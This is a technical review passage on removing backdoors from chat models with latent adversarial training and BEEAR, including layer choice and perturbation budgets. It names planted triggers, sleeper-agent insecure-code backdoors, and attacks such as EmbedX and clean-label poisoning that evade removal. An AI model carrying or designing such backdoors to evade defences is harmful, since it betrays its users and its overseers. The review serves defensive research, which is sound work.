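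It is also unclear whether the backdoors are gone or only harder to set off. Sheshadri and colleagues say that their results support, but do not confirm, the hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind bad behaviour. In their experiments on unlearning dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, they retrained the models on the same two examples up to 20 times. This recovered about 60% of the performance lost to unlearning when LAT had been used, and 75% when it had not. They did not run such a test on the backdoored models. It would be useful because developers often fine-tune a model further after making it safe.

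Li and Kim (2026) found that models store the link between trigger and behaviour redundantly across layers. If so, a removal method can disable one copy of the link and leave others in place, which is a reason to check for surviving backdoors even after a large improvement in reward. Li and Kim also say that existing removal methods typically require knowledge of the trigger, a clean reference model or aggressive fine-tuning, and that many work only on classifiers. That description doesn't fit DPO-LAT well, since it doesn't need to know the trigger and was tested on chat models.

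It is fair to conclude only that targeted LAT can greatly weaken a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter chat model if the developer has good examples of the planted behaviour.

### Choices the experiment varied and choices it fixed

The backdoor experiment varied only whether the attacker was present and whether proxy triggers were present. All the LAT runs perturbed the same four layers and aimed at the same kind of answer. The published results do not compare backdoor removal across different layers, budgets, types of target or numbers of attack steps.

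The evidence therefore supports the recipe as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from targeting harmful answers and how much from attacking at four layers. An untargeted attack on the same layers, or a targeted attack at layer 4 alone, might have done nearly as well or might have failed. The experiment also lacked a run with random perturbations, the control that Casper and colleagues had used. Random noise seems unlikely to account for all of the 14-point change, but it could account for part of it.

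Sheshadri and colleagues tried other settings in their wider work. They report that LAT can be hard to configure and that the dataset, layers and perturbation size all had a marked effect. They compared targeted with untargeted attacks in their jailbreak experiments and tried several combinations of layers for unlearning, but the best settings for those tasks may not be the best for backdoor removal. The missing comparisons for backdoor removal should be fairly easy to run, since they released their code, with a notebook for that task, and several of the retrained models.

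They always computed a separate perturbation for each example, but speculated that a universal perturbation, shared by all prompts, might better target the main mechanism behind the unwanted behaviour. A trigger that works on any request hints at such a mechanism, because the same string changes the model's behaviour in the same way whatever the request.

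## The case for one perturbation shared by all prompts

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposed a removal method that uses a universal perturbation, a month before Sheshadri and colleagues released their paper. The name stands for Backdoor Embedding Entrapment and Adversarial Removal, where "embedding" means the activations at a middle layer, not the token embeddings described earlier.

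As before, let f(x′) − f(x) be the shift in activations that the trigger causes. The recipes described so far search for a separate perturbation on each prompt. Zeng and colleagues start from the premise that the shift is nearly the same on all of them:

$$f(x_i') - f(x_i) \approx d \quad \text{for every prompt } i$$

The attacker then has only one unknown, d, and every prompt provides information about it. Researchers who had the trigger could estimate d by taking the mean activations for responses that show the backdoor behaviour and subtracting the mean for a comparison group. Kim and colleagues describe this as a common way to obtain a steering vector, which researchers add to activations to bring out a behaviour. A developer without the trigger has no such responses to average, so BEEAR searches for d by gradient descent.

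### Evidence for a common shift

The evidence for the premise is a set of plots from six backdoored models. Zeng and colleagues took activations at layer 9 of 32, with and without the trigger. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which points vary most, to plot the activations in two dimensions instead of thousands. In all six models, the triggered prompts lay apart from the untriggered ones, and the shift from one group to the other was consistent. The models had different triggers in different positions, and one was backdoored to write insecure code rather than to answer harmful requests.

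Plots like these leave out almost all of the dimensions, so they can make a shift look more uniform than it is. Zeng and colleagues do not quantify how much the shift varies between prompts. *CEPA* (2024) measures such variation to detect backdoors in image classifiers. It flags a backdoor when the internal shift varies unusually little around its mean and the mean is unusually large. A common shift is suspicious because ordinary adversarial attacks on two images need not produce one.

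The plots also lack a control. Adding the same harmless phrase to every prompt would probably shift the activations similarly across prompts, even in a model with no backdoor, especially if the phrase came last. A uniform shift might therefore reflect the trigger's words without causing the bad behaviour. Adding the average shift to the activations of untriggered prompts would test whether it causes that behaviour.

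*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes such a test on image models. In each model, a single direction in the residual stream controlled the backdoor, which supports the premise. But when the trigger varied from image to image, adding a fixed vector in the earlier layers did not reproduce the trigger's full success rate. A common direction may exist only for some triggers, or only from a certain depth.

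### The search and the training

BEEAR needs three sets of examples. For chat models, the first pairs 400 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection with safe responses. The safe responses are easy to get because the backdoored model still refuses when the trigger is absent, so it can generate them itself. The second set pairs the same requests with the single token "Sure" as the unwanted response. The third contains 300 ordinary conversations.

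"Sure" is a deliberately vague guess at the planted behaviour. Some of the backdoored models open their harmful answers with other words, such as "Here you go" or the title of a book. But a chat model that begins by agreeing tends to comply, so one token can represent many harmful answers.

Let h be the unwanted response to a request x, and s the safe one. The attacker looks for

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\,h_i\big)-L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\,s_i\big)\Big]$$

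The first term falls as "Sure" becomes more likely, and the second falls as the refusal becomes less likely. As in DPO-LAT, the attack makes bad behaviour more likely and good behaviour less likely. Unlike in DPO-LAT, δ has no subscript i, so one perturbation has to work on average across the 150 requests the attacker samples for each search.

The perturbation starts at zero, and the attacker takes enough gradient steps for it to converge. It acts on the last five tokens of the prompt at layer 9, so in these models it has 20,480 numbers (5 × 4,096), however many prompts there are.

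Neither the formula nor the published algorithm sets a maximum size for the perturbation δ, and the attacker never projects δ back within one. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) defines latent adversarial training by a perturbation that is specific to each input and has a limited norm. BEEAR's perturbation has neither property, though BEEAR alternates between attack and training in the same way. In practice, the starting point, step length and number of steps limit how large δ grows, but they do not guarantee that it stays realistic. A large enough δ could override the prompt's effect at those five positions and make any model produce "Sure".

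The training steps then hold δ fixed and adjust the weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\,s_i\big)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}L\big(g(f(p_j)),\,q_j\big)$$

The first sum trains the model to refuse harmful requests despite the perturbation. The second, like the benign loss in DPO-LAT, rewards good answers q to ordinary prompts p. After the model has trained against the same δ for several steps, the attacker optimizes a new one, starting from zero.

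Zeng and colleagues stop training when the model's helpfulness levels off, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger could do the same. They measure helpfulness with MT-Bench, a set of questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

### Results on eight models

The test models fall into three groups:

- Five are copies of Llama-2-7b-Chat whose backdoors came from supervised fine-tuning. Four of them learned from only 107 harmful instructions, about half with a trigger, which was either a 12-token phrase or the word "SUDO" and came either before or after the request. The fifth has a 60-token trigger that surrounds the request.
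- Two come from the backdoor competition, where the poison was in the human feedback. Their triggers are "CalatheaOrnata" and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!".
- One is a copy of Mistral-7B-Instruct that Zeng and colleagues trained on Anthropic's sleeper-agent data.

In the table, a backdoor succeeds when the model fails to refuse a triggered request or, for the code model, writes insecure code.

| Backdoor | Success rate before | After BEEAR | MT-Bench before | After BEEAR |
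|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens, after request | 90.8% | 5.0% | 4.69 | 5.18 |
| "SUDO", after request | 88.3% | 9.2% | 4.99 | 5.11 |
| 12 tokens, before request | 90.0% | 8.3% | 4.67 | 4.95 |
| "SUDO", before request | 85.0% | 7.5% | 3.62 | 4.23 |
| 60 tokens, around request | 82.5% | 0.0% | 5.64 | 5.65 |
| CalatheaOrnata | 99.2% | 0.8% | 2.96 | 4.10 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 95.0% | 2.5% | 3.92 | 4.17 |
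| Insecure code in 2024 | 47% | 0% | 4.33 | 4.40 |

Zeng and colleagues summarise the result on the human-feedback backdoors as a fall from above 95% to below 1%. The final figure is correct for "CalatheaOrnata", where the model complied with one of 120 test requests after removal, but not for "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", where it complied with three. A stricter measure, which counts only answers that GPT-4 rates as maximally harmful, gives 0.8% for both.

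The backdoor's success rate in chat models is the share of answers that contain no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The list includes ordinary words such as "never" and "is not", so some harmful answers may be counted as refusals. But the GPT-4 scores follow the same pattern as the success rates, so the list is unlikely to explain the improvement.

Sheshadri and colleagues used the same two competition models, so BEEAR can be roughly compared with DPO-LAT. On "CalatheaOrnata", BEEAR raised the average safety reward with the trigger from −12.8 to 2.7, within 0.1 points of the reward without the trigger. DPO-LAT raised it to 1.6 and left a gap of 1.5 points. The test prompts and training data differed, so this doesn't establish that BEEAR is better, but it does show that a shared perturbation was enough to remove most of this backdoor's effect.

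The code result is less certain because it rests on only 17 programming tasks. The triggered model completed eight of them insecurely before removal and none afterwards, but a model that still wrote insecure code on 16% of such tasks would write none in 17 tasks about one time in twenty. The developer also had a much better guess at the unwanted behaviour than "Sure", because the examples were 1,000 samples from the sleeper-agent dataset itself, although not ones that Zeng and colleagues had used to plant the backdoor. The experiment does extend the evidence to exploitable code, which the targeted LAT experiments left out.

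The perturbation helped, but ordinary fine-tuning accounted for much of the improvement. In the version of their paper published in November 2024, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the first model in the table on the same refusals and ordinary conversations without the perturbation. The success rate fell from 90.8% to 57.5% after two passes through the data and to 29.2% after five, compared with 5.0% under BEEAR. This backdoor was probably easy to remove, since ordinary preference training had no such effect on "CalatheaOrnata". The same comparison on the competition models would have been more informative.

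The published version also tests that model on requests from two other collections. The success rate after removal was 12.7% on one and 25.0% on the other, well above the 5.0% on held-out AdvBench requests. The rates by the GPT-4 measure were 8.2% and 2.5%, which means that many of the extra answers contained no refusal phrase but were not maximally harmful.

### Helpfulness and ordinary-task data

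MT-Bench scores rose on all eight models, by 0.01 to 1.14 points, probably because planting the backdoors had damaged the models. One backdoored copy of Llama-2-7b-Chat scored 3.62, compared with 6.37 for the original model, and BEEAR raised its score only to 4.23. Zeng and colleagues also used MT-Bench to decide when to stop, which may have slightly inflated the final scores, and they acknowledge that the benchmark mostly measures style. On IFEval, a separate test of how precisely a model follows instructions, the first model's scores rose by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points.

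On that same model, Zeng and colleagues varied how many ordinary conversations the training steps used alongside 150 refusals. With none, the training loss rewarded only refusals, and helpfulness collapsed.

About 50 conversations were enough to prevent the collapse and preserve helpfulness, and a wide range of ratios between conversations and refusals worked. Both findings come from a single model whose backdoor was fairly easy to remove, so 50 is a rough guide at best.

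### Shared and separate perturbations compared

An attacker that computes a separate perturbation for each prompt can exploit features specific to that prompt. For example, it might alter the model's representation of a request about explosives so that the model treats it as a question about fireworks. Training the model to resist this does little to counter a trigger's effect on other requests. A shared perturbation has to work on many unrelated requests at once, so it cannot rely on features specific to one prompt.

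On paper, separate perturbations are still the more powerful attack. With the same budget for both,

$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i L_i(\delta)\ \le\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_{\delta_i} L_i(\delta_i)$$

where L_i is the loss on prompt i. Any shared perturbation is also available to an attacker that treats prompts separately, so a model that withstands the worst separate perturbations also withstands the worst shared one.

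Training rarely makes the model robust to every allowed perturbation, so it matters which ones the attacker picks. Suppose there are two prompts. Perturbation A raises the loss by 5 on the first and 1 on the second, B does the reverse, and C raises it by 4 on both. Separate attacks use A on the first prompt and B on the second, so the model never trains against C. A shared attack uses C, which resembles a trigger because it works on both prompts.

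*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) reports a similar trade-off in image classifiers. Ordinary adversarial training, which uses a separate perturbation for each image, defended surprisingly well against universal perturbations, but training against shared perturbations achieved high robustness with a smaller loss of accuracy. However, those perturbations changed pixels, and neither version of *BEEAR* compares shared with separate perturbations on a backdoored language model.

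Sharing one perturbation doesn't guarantee that the search finds the backdoor, either. Zeng and colleagues liken the trigger's shift to directions other researchers had found that move chat models between complying and refusing. Those directions also exist in models without backdoors, so the search may find a general refusal direction, and training may make the model robust to changes along it. This would still defeat a backdoor that works by turning refusals off, but would do less against one that works another way. That could be why "Sure" is a good enough target for chat models, where the backdoor turns refusals off.

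The method has a more basic problem if the trigger produces no common shift, because no single δ can then stand in for the trigger. Zeng and colleagues suggested that an attacker might evade BEEAR by spreading the triggered states along more varied paths, but doubted that such a backdoor would work reliably. A later attack, EmbedX, seems to have come close to achieving this. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that EmbedX constrains how its trigger changes the model's representations, which makes the backdoor harder for a universal search to find. It also reports that EmbedX's developers found BEEAR offered almost no defence.

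BEEAR can also fail against backdoors that were not designed to resist it. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from BEEAR's, tested it on two kinds of poisoning. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to training examples and changes their labels to the desired wrong answer. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the desired label. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, BEEAR reduced the average success rate of dirty-label backdoors to 17%, but clean-label backdoors still worked about 90% of the time. Two other models showed the same pattern. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper lists identical success rates without a defence for all three models while its other tables give different ones, but the gap between the two kinds of poisoning is too large for this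 inconsistency to explain.

Zeng, Niu and colleagues attribute the gap to how the models store the two kinds of backdoor. They split the activations into simpler components and examined those that contributed most to the planted behaviour. For dirty-label backdoors, 47% of these components became strongly active only when a poisoned model received the trigger. For clean-label backdoors the figure was 21%, and the largest group was also active in normal processing. A search for one separable shift would therefore suit dirty-label backdoors better. The researchers did not measure whether clean-label triggers shift activations in a common direction, so the lack of one is a plausible but unproven explanation for BEEAR's failure.

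## Where in the network to perturb

In 32-layer language models, Casper and colleagues perturb layer 4, Zeng and colleagues perturb layer 9, and Sheshadri and colleagues perturb layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 together. Of the three teams, only Zeng and colleagues have published a comparison of layers on backdoored models.

### What a perturbation at one layer can reach

Suppose a model's activations after layer ℓ are h_ℓ on an ordinary prompt, and h_ℓ + d_ℓ when the prompt also contains the trigger. Later layers work only from the activations that reach them. If F_{ℓ→m} stands for everything the network computes between layer ℓ and a later layer m, the trigger's effect at layer m is

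$$d_m = F_{\ell\to m}(h_\ell + d_\ell) - F_{\ell\to m}(h_\ell)$$

An attacker that finds d_ℓ therefore reproduces the trigger's effect at every later layer without perturbing those layers too. But the layers before the perturbation still process a prompt without the trigger, so any part of them that detects the trigger stays inactive.

The training step can still change the early layers, because it updates weights on both sides of the perturbation. But the loss does not favor changing weights that matter only when the trigger is present. For example, if a word in the trigger never occurs in the training prompts, the vector that the model looks up for that word before the first layer receives no gradient. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) reports that changes to these vectors were an important part of the backdoor in small models. LAT without the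 trigger would leave them unchanged, and could only train the rest of the network to behave well when it receives the trigger's signal.

This reasoning implies a trade-off between how easily the attacker can imitate the trigger and how many layers can learn to resist, though it is not an experimental result. Perturbing after layer 4 leaves 28 layers that can learn to resist, but the attacker has to imitate something close to the trigger's raw features. After layer 28, the trigger's effect may have become a simple shift that is easy to find, but only four layers remain. The attacker can also force particular words into the output from there, which is the shortcut Jermyn wanted to rule out. The best place to perturb would be soon after the network has combined the trigger's features into one signal.

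*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) gives some idea of where a model forms its representation of a backdoor trigger. The researchers studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters whose backdoors make them switch language. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to find out which ones carry a behaviour. In these models, the trigger representation formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, which would be roughly layers 3 to 8 in a 32-layer model.

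An attacker needs features that produce the backdoor behaviour when activated without the trigger, and these may not be at the layer where the trigger is easiest to detect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined backdoors that make models continue English prompts in French or German. It found separate features for detecting the trigger, carrying the signal along the residual stream and keeping track of the new language later on. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch in language. Suppressing certain residual-stream features did stop the switch, and activating some features produced the new language without the trigger.

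Late perturbations make more sense in classifiers than in chat models. The method in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) estimates the shift that sends inputs to the attacker's chosen class, adds it just before the final layer, and fine-tunes the classifier to give the correct label anyway. Such a backdoor only has to select one label, so one shift at the end can represent it. But a backdoored chat model has to write an answer that fits the request, and a shift just before the output would mostly favour particular words.

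### Attacking the prompt instead of a middle layer

Zeng and colleagues also tried attacking the prompt itself, the earliest possible point. They searched for a single string of tokens that made the model comply when appended to many different harmful requests. They then trained the model to refuse despite the string, and repeated the process. They tested this on two copies of Llama-2-7b-Chat with the same 12-token trigger, placed after the request in one and before it in the other. The table gives the share of triggered requests on which the backdoor still worked.

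| Attack | Trigger after request | Trigger before request | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 90.0% | |
| 3 tokens after the request | 41.7% | 87.5% | 10–11 hours |
| 12 tokens after the request | 6.6% | 79.2% | 21–23 hours |
| Layer 9, last 5 tokens | 5.0% | 8.3% | 0.1 hours |

The prompt search worked well only when its string matched the real trigger in both length and position, as expected from the reasoning above for an attack that has to imitate raw features. At layer 9, perturbing five tokens removed most of either backdoor.

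However, the attacks in this comparison differ in more than depth. Searching over tokens means choosing among separate words, which is much harder than following a gradient through activations and probably accounts for most of the difference in running time. Casper and colleagues' adversarial training on embeddings is a fairer test of an early attack because embeddings, like activations, are continuous. It removed backdoors better than perturbing layer 4 did on one of their two datasets, so an early attack does not always fail.

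### The layer sweep on eight backdoors

To choose a layer for BEEAR, Zeng and colleagues ran it separately at every layer from 1 to 31 on each of their eight backdoored models. Each run lasted up to 15 epochs, and each epoch consisted of finding one perturbation and training the model against it. They recorded the first epoch at which the backdoor's success rate fell below 25%. If it never did, they counted that layer as a failure for that model.

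Perturbing layers 9 to 12 generally worked best, although the most effective layer differed from model to model. Layer 9, which was used for the main results, worked on all eight models.

This range begins just after the depth where the language-switching models formed their representation of the trigger. That fits the idea of attacking soon after the representation forms, but the two results come from different models and different kinds of backdoor.

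The sweep measures how quickly perturbing a layer removes the backdoor more than how thoroughly. A layer that reaches 24% in two epochs and then stops improving ranks above one that reaches zero in six. A layer that ends at 26% counts as a failure, just like one that has no effect on the backdoor. The criterion also doesn't measure helpfulness, so a model that refused every request would pass. The threshold is easiest to meet for the code model, where a drop from eight insecure answers to four would be enough.

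For chat models, the success rate depends on matching phrases in the answers, which can distort a comparison between layers. *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this problem in a different removal method, which adds a vector to the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Layer 20 was the best place to add the vector when judged by attack success rate, but earlier layers did better on a measure that allowed for refusals in different words. The method's overall success also fell from 95% to 46% on that measure. GPT-4's ratings broadly agreed with the phrase matching in BEEAR's main results, but those results cover only layer 9.

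Activations in a residual stream tend to grow with depth, so a perturbation of a given length is relatively smaller at a later layer. Zeng and colleagues do not describe adjusting BEEAR's step length for this. BEEAR may have done badly at some of the later layers because the attack was too weak there, and longer steps might have worked.

On their project page, Zeng and colleagues present the sweep as evidence that BEEAR is robust to the choice of layer. That seems overstated, since the recommended range covers only four of the 31 layers they tried. Seven of the eight models are also versions of Llama-2-7B, so they are less varied than they sound. The sweep is still the best evidence available on which layer to perturb, because it measures the removal of actual backdoors and covers almost the whole depth of the network.

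### Which tokens to perturb

An attacker must also choose which tokens' activations to change. BEEAR perturbs only the end of the prompt, because a language model's next word depends most on the last few tokens. In a separate experiment at layer 9, Zeng and colleagues varied how many final tokens the perturbation covered, with the same 25% threshold and 15-epoch limit. Any fixed number from five to nine worked for all eight backdoors.

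The number of tokens did not have to match the trigger's length, since the same five tokens worked for both the two-token trigger "SUDO" and the 60-token trigger. The trigger's position did not matter much either. This agrees with *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, which reports that moving a trigger around the prompt barely changes a backdoored model's response.

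The reason is probably attention, the part of each layer that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. By layer 9, attention may have carried the trigger's signal from anywhere in the prompt to the end. In the first few layers, little of the signal may have reached the last five tokens, so perturbing them there wouldn't imitate the trigger's effect. If so, the best layer depends on which tokens the attacker can change. BEEAR might favour layers 9 to 12 partly because it perturbs only the last few tokens, and an attack on the whole prompt might work at an earlier layer. The sweep doesn't test this, because it perturbed the same five tokens at every layer.

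Sheshadri and colleagues perturb every token of the prompt but none in the answer, because the attack steps optimize toward the harmful answer and the training step toward the harmless one. The two answers contain different words and usually differ in length, so a perturbation fitted to the tokens of one would fit the other poorly. The prompt is the same in both cases. Perturbing only the prompt also makes the attack more like a trigger, which sits in the prompt and influences the answer from there.

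This gives their attacker far more freedom than BEEAR's. For a 100-token prompt, it can adjust about 1.6 million numbers across the four layers, 80 times as many as BEEAR's attacker, and it can choose new values for every prompt.

### Why Casper and colleagues chose early layers

Casper and colleagues ran LAT at different layers of DeBERTa-v3-large, the 24-layer model that recognises descriptions of injuries, and averaged three training runs. Most early layers did fairly well, and layer 3 did best. To make the layers comparable, they set the budget to a fixed share of the size of the activations in each batch, which avoids the problem with later layers in BEEAR's sweep.

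However, this experiment tested the classifier on ordinary passages and on passages that people had written to fool it, not on backdoor removal. A good layer to perturb for resisting misleading descriptions of injuries may not be a good one for removing a planted behaviour. Also, DeBERTa outputs a single classification, whereas a chat model writes an answer one token at a time.

Layer 3 of 24 and layer 4 of 32 are both one eighth of the way through their networks. But Casper and colleagues give no layer-by-layer results for Llama-2, so it isn't clear how much better layer 4 was than layer 9, or whether it was better at all for backdoors. Their backdoor results for Llama-2 at layer 4 were mixed, so they are not strong evidence for that layer.

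Casper and colleagues also tried perturbing the attention queries, keys and values in Llama-2, but consistently got the best results from perturbing the residual stream directly. They give no figures for this comparison. Attention computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token, and compares the token's query with other tokens' keys to determine how much of each one's value to copy. A likely reason for the result is that a change to one of these vectors acts only through that layer's attention, while a change to the residual stream is passed to every later layer. All three recipes perturb the residual stream.

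### What training at layer 4 does to later layers

A perturbation at an early layer can change how a model represents things much deeper in the network. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) studied this in three versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, none of which had a backdoor. One was the original model, one was retrained with perturbations at layer 4 using Casper and colleagues' code, and one was retrained with perturbations at the embeddings.

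For each model, they took the average activations at layer 14 on 100 harmful requests and subtracted the average on 100 harmless ones. Earlier research had found that the resulting direction, r, largely controls whether a chat model refuses. If r has length 1, removing it from an activation vector x gives

$$x' = x - (r \cdot x)\,r$$

The direction was removed at every layer and token while the model responded to 520 harmful requests. Directions taken from one model were also tested on another. The table shows how often each model still refused.

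| Model | Its own direction removed | Original model's direction removed | LAT model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT at layer 4 | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

The refusal direction from the LAT model was the most damaging for all three models. Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT made refusal easier to capture in a single direction, although they had expected perturbations to spread it out. In the LAT model, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in how activations differed between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% in the model with perturbed embeddings.

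They also say that LAT did notably worse than the original model when each model's own direction was removed, but the difference is only 3.5 percentage points and the confidence intervals overlap, so it could be due to chance. The 21-point gap between LAT and the model with perturbed embeddings is much too large to be due to chance.

When the researchers repeated the attack with directions from other layers, layer 14 remained the most effective in all three models, so training at layer 4 did not move refusal to a different depth. At layers 2 to 4 of the LAT model, removing the direction often produced invalid answers instead of refusals or compliance. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the perturbation might explain this at layer 4, but they have no explanation for layers 2 and 3. Training may also have changed the weights before layer 4, so that those layers produced activations that better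 withstood the perturbation.

The finding raises a concern about using early perturbations to remove backdoors. Many backdoors in chat models work by turning off refusals. If LAT concentrates refusal in fewer directions, a surviving trigger that pushes along them could be more effective. This is still a hypothesis, because the experiment didn't test triggers, and removing a direction from every layer is a much stronger intervention than adding a word to a prompt.

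### One layer or several

Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing several layers, each with its own budget, typically worked better than perturbing one. After trying different choices, they settled on four evenly spaced layers as a rule of thumb. For jailbreaks, they perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, which are somewhat later than the layers they used for backdoors. They don't give figures comparing one layer with several, or say which tasks the comparison covered. Some of the advantage may come from a larger total perturbation, since the four budgets add up.

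In principle, perturbing one layer should be enough, because the formula for d_m implies that a perfect imitation of the trigger's effect at layer 4 would reproduce its effects at layers 12, 20 and 28. The case for perturbing more layers therefore depends on the attacker's search being imperfect. If the search at layer 4 fails to find the trigger's effect, an attack at layer 12 may still find it in a simpler form. Perturbing several layers also helps a developer who doesn't know how deep the signal forms.

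Li and Kim found that models store the link between trigger and behaviour redundantly across layers, which supports perturbing at least one early layer. An attack at layer 20 doesn't activate any copies of the link in layers 5 to 19, so training might not weaken them. A successful attack at layer 4 would activate all of those copies.

Attacking several layers together may also have drawbacks. The attack may succeed most easily through layer 28, close to the output, and the model may then learn mainly to resist the perturbation there. Because every attack perturbs all four layers, the model never has to resist a strong perturbation at layer 4 alone during training. The combined perturbations may also be unrealistic, because a real trigger's effect at layer 12 follows from its effect at layer 4, while the attack can perturb each layer independently. BEEAR's results show that perturbing a single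 layer can be enough to remove most of a backdoor's effect.

Sheshadri and colleagues themselves perturbed a single layer for one of their unlearning methods, which trains the model to scramble its activations at a chosen layer when given dangerous text. They tried several combinations of layers and got the best results from attacking just before the chosen layer, while attacking an earlier layer needed a smaller budget. That result probably doesn't carry over to backdoors, because this method's loss depends on activations at the chosen layer, and a perturbation after that layer couldn't affect it.

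Other removal methods act throughout the network, so they don't require choosing one layer. In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) observed that activations change smoothly from layer to layer in clean models but become unstable in backdoored models when the trigger is present. They fine-tune with adversarial perturbations and penalise inconsistency between layers, which doesn't require knowing the trigger. Kim and colleagues' method does require the trigger, and edits one layer after another to remove the backdoor's direction. They found that this direction overlaps with the one for refusal, and that simply deleting it makes the model less safe, so their edits preserve the part that refusal depends on. Both methods treat a backdoor as extending across layers, but neither study directly compares perturbing one layer with perturbing several in LAT.

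### Whether one layer works for every backdoor

Perturbing layer 9 worked on all eight backdoors in BEEAR's sweep, but all the triggers were fixed strings of text. A network can probably detect a fixed string within a few layers, as the language-switching models did. Other triggers may take more layers to detect. In Anthropic's sleeper agents, which respond to the year, the signal was clearest a little before the middle of the network.

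In Jermyn's extreme example, a model misbehaves when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. The model has to multiply the numbers it is given to check whether they are correct. An attacker who perturbs a layer before the multiplication would have to supply activations that represent the right factors, which could be as hard as finding them. At a layer after the multiplication, the attacker could just change the result of the check from incorrect to correct. Layer 9 would be a good choice only if the model had finished the calculation by that layer.

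The best layer may therefore depend on how much computation the trigger requires, which a developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot determine. For a fixed phrase in a 32-layer chat model, the evidence most directly supports perturbing layers 9 to 12, at least when the attack uses one shared perturbation on the last few tokens. If the trigger could be more complex, perturbing layers at several depths is a reasonable precaution, although the published experiments have not tested this on such a trigger.

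## How large the perturbation may be

Wherever an attack perturbs the network, a developer has to decide how far it may move the activations. Casper and colleagues limit this distance with a budget, ε, as do Sheshadri and colleagues, but BEEAR sets no limit. The attack may never reach the backdoor if ε is too small, and it may end up at states unrelated to the backdoor if ε is too large.

### What the budget measures

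For a prompt of s tokens, the perturbation at one layer is a table of numbers with a row for each token and a column for each of the d numbers in the residual stream. The Euclidean norm, also written L2, treats the table as one long vector and measures its length:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{s}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\delta_{t,j}^2}\ \le\ \epsilon$$

Read literally, Sheshadri and colleagues' paper sets this constraint at each layer, with one limit for the whole prompt. But they never state explicitly that the limit covers the whole prompt, and a programmer could just as easily apply it to each token's row separately. On a 100-token prompt, a limit of 1 per token allows a total length of up to 10, because √100 = 10. A limit of 1 for the whole prompt leaves each token only 0.1 if the attacker spreads the perturbation evenly, and less on longer prompts. Anyone copying a value of ε from one program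 to another should check whether each applies the limit per token or to the whole prompt.

The perturbation size is also hard to interpret. In an image, a change of 4/255 means four brightness levels out of 255, and anyone can look at the result. Activations have no such scale, and their typical size differs between models and layers. Casper and colleagues list this as a limitation of LAT, and add that the perturbation size is difficult to choose in a principled way. Sheshadri and colleagues found the size influential and chose ε by trial runs in every experiment, but they don't report how the other values performed.

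### A toy example

Suppose a backdoor switches on when the activations at one layer move at least 2 units in a particular direction. The numbers are invented, but a single direction is realistic. Kim and colleagues found that one direction in activation space can largely capture a language model's backdoor behaviour.

If u is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the backdoor switches on when u · δ ≥ 2. The attacker gets furthest by pointing the whole perturbation along u:

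$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon} u\cdot\delta=\epsilon$$

With ε = 1, the attacker can get only halfway. The planted behaviour never appears during training, so the loss doesn't penalise the weights behind it, however long training lasts. In a real network, though, moving halfway might make the planted behaviour slightly more likely, and training could then reduce it.

With ε = 2.5, the attacker can set off the backdoor using any perturbation of length 2.5 within about 37 degrees of u. Few directions are that close to u when there are thousands of dimensions. In Llama-2-7B, a random perturbation of the same length on one token would typically move the activations only about 0.04 units along u (2.5 divided by √4,096), so it would almost never set off the backdoor.

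With ε = 10, the attacker can still reach the backdoor, but it can also reach many states that no real prompt produces. Suppose that no two real prompts have activations more than 5 units apart at this layer. Then a perturbation of length 10 always ends in such an artificial state. If the planted behaviour raises the loss to 6 and one of the artificial states raises it to 15, the attacker will select the artificial state. Training then teaches the model to handle that state, and the backdoor may survive even though it was well within the perturbation limit.

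### Comparing budgets between recipes

Now suppose the attacker perturbs layers 4, 12, 20 and 28, with ε = 1 at each. The residual stream carries each change forward, so if all four perturbations point along u and the layers in between don't alter them, the total shift is 2 units after layer 12, 3 after layer 20 and 4 after layer 28. The attacker can therefore set off the backdoor with perturbations that would each be too small alone, provided the network uses the backdoor's signal late enough. If it uses the signal at layer 10, only the perturbation at layer 4 can contribute, and the shift is 1 unit short of the 2 needed.

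The budgets in recent papers vary widely. None of the following three comes from a backdoor experiment, but they show how little the number means by itself:

- *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) sets ε to 2.0 and perturbs four layers in each of three models.
- *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a limit of 6.0 and perturbs the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24.
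- *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) lists a budget of 0.05. Its version of standard LAT perturbs one layer, and only the last 20 tokens of the text.

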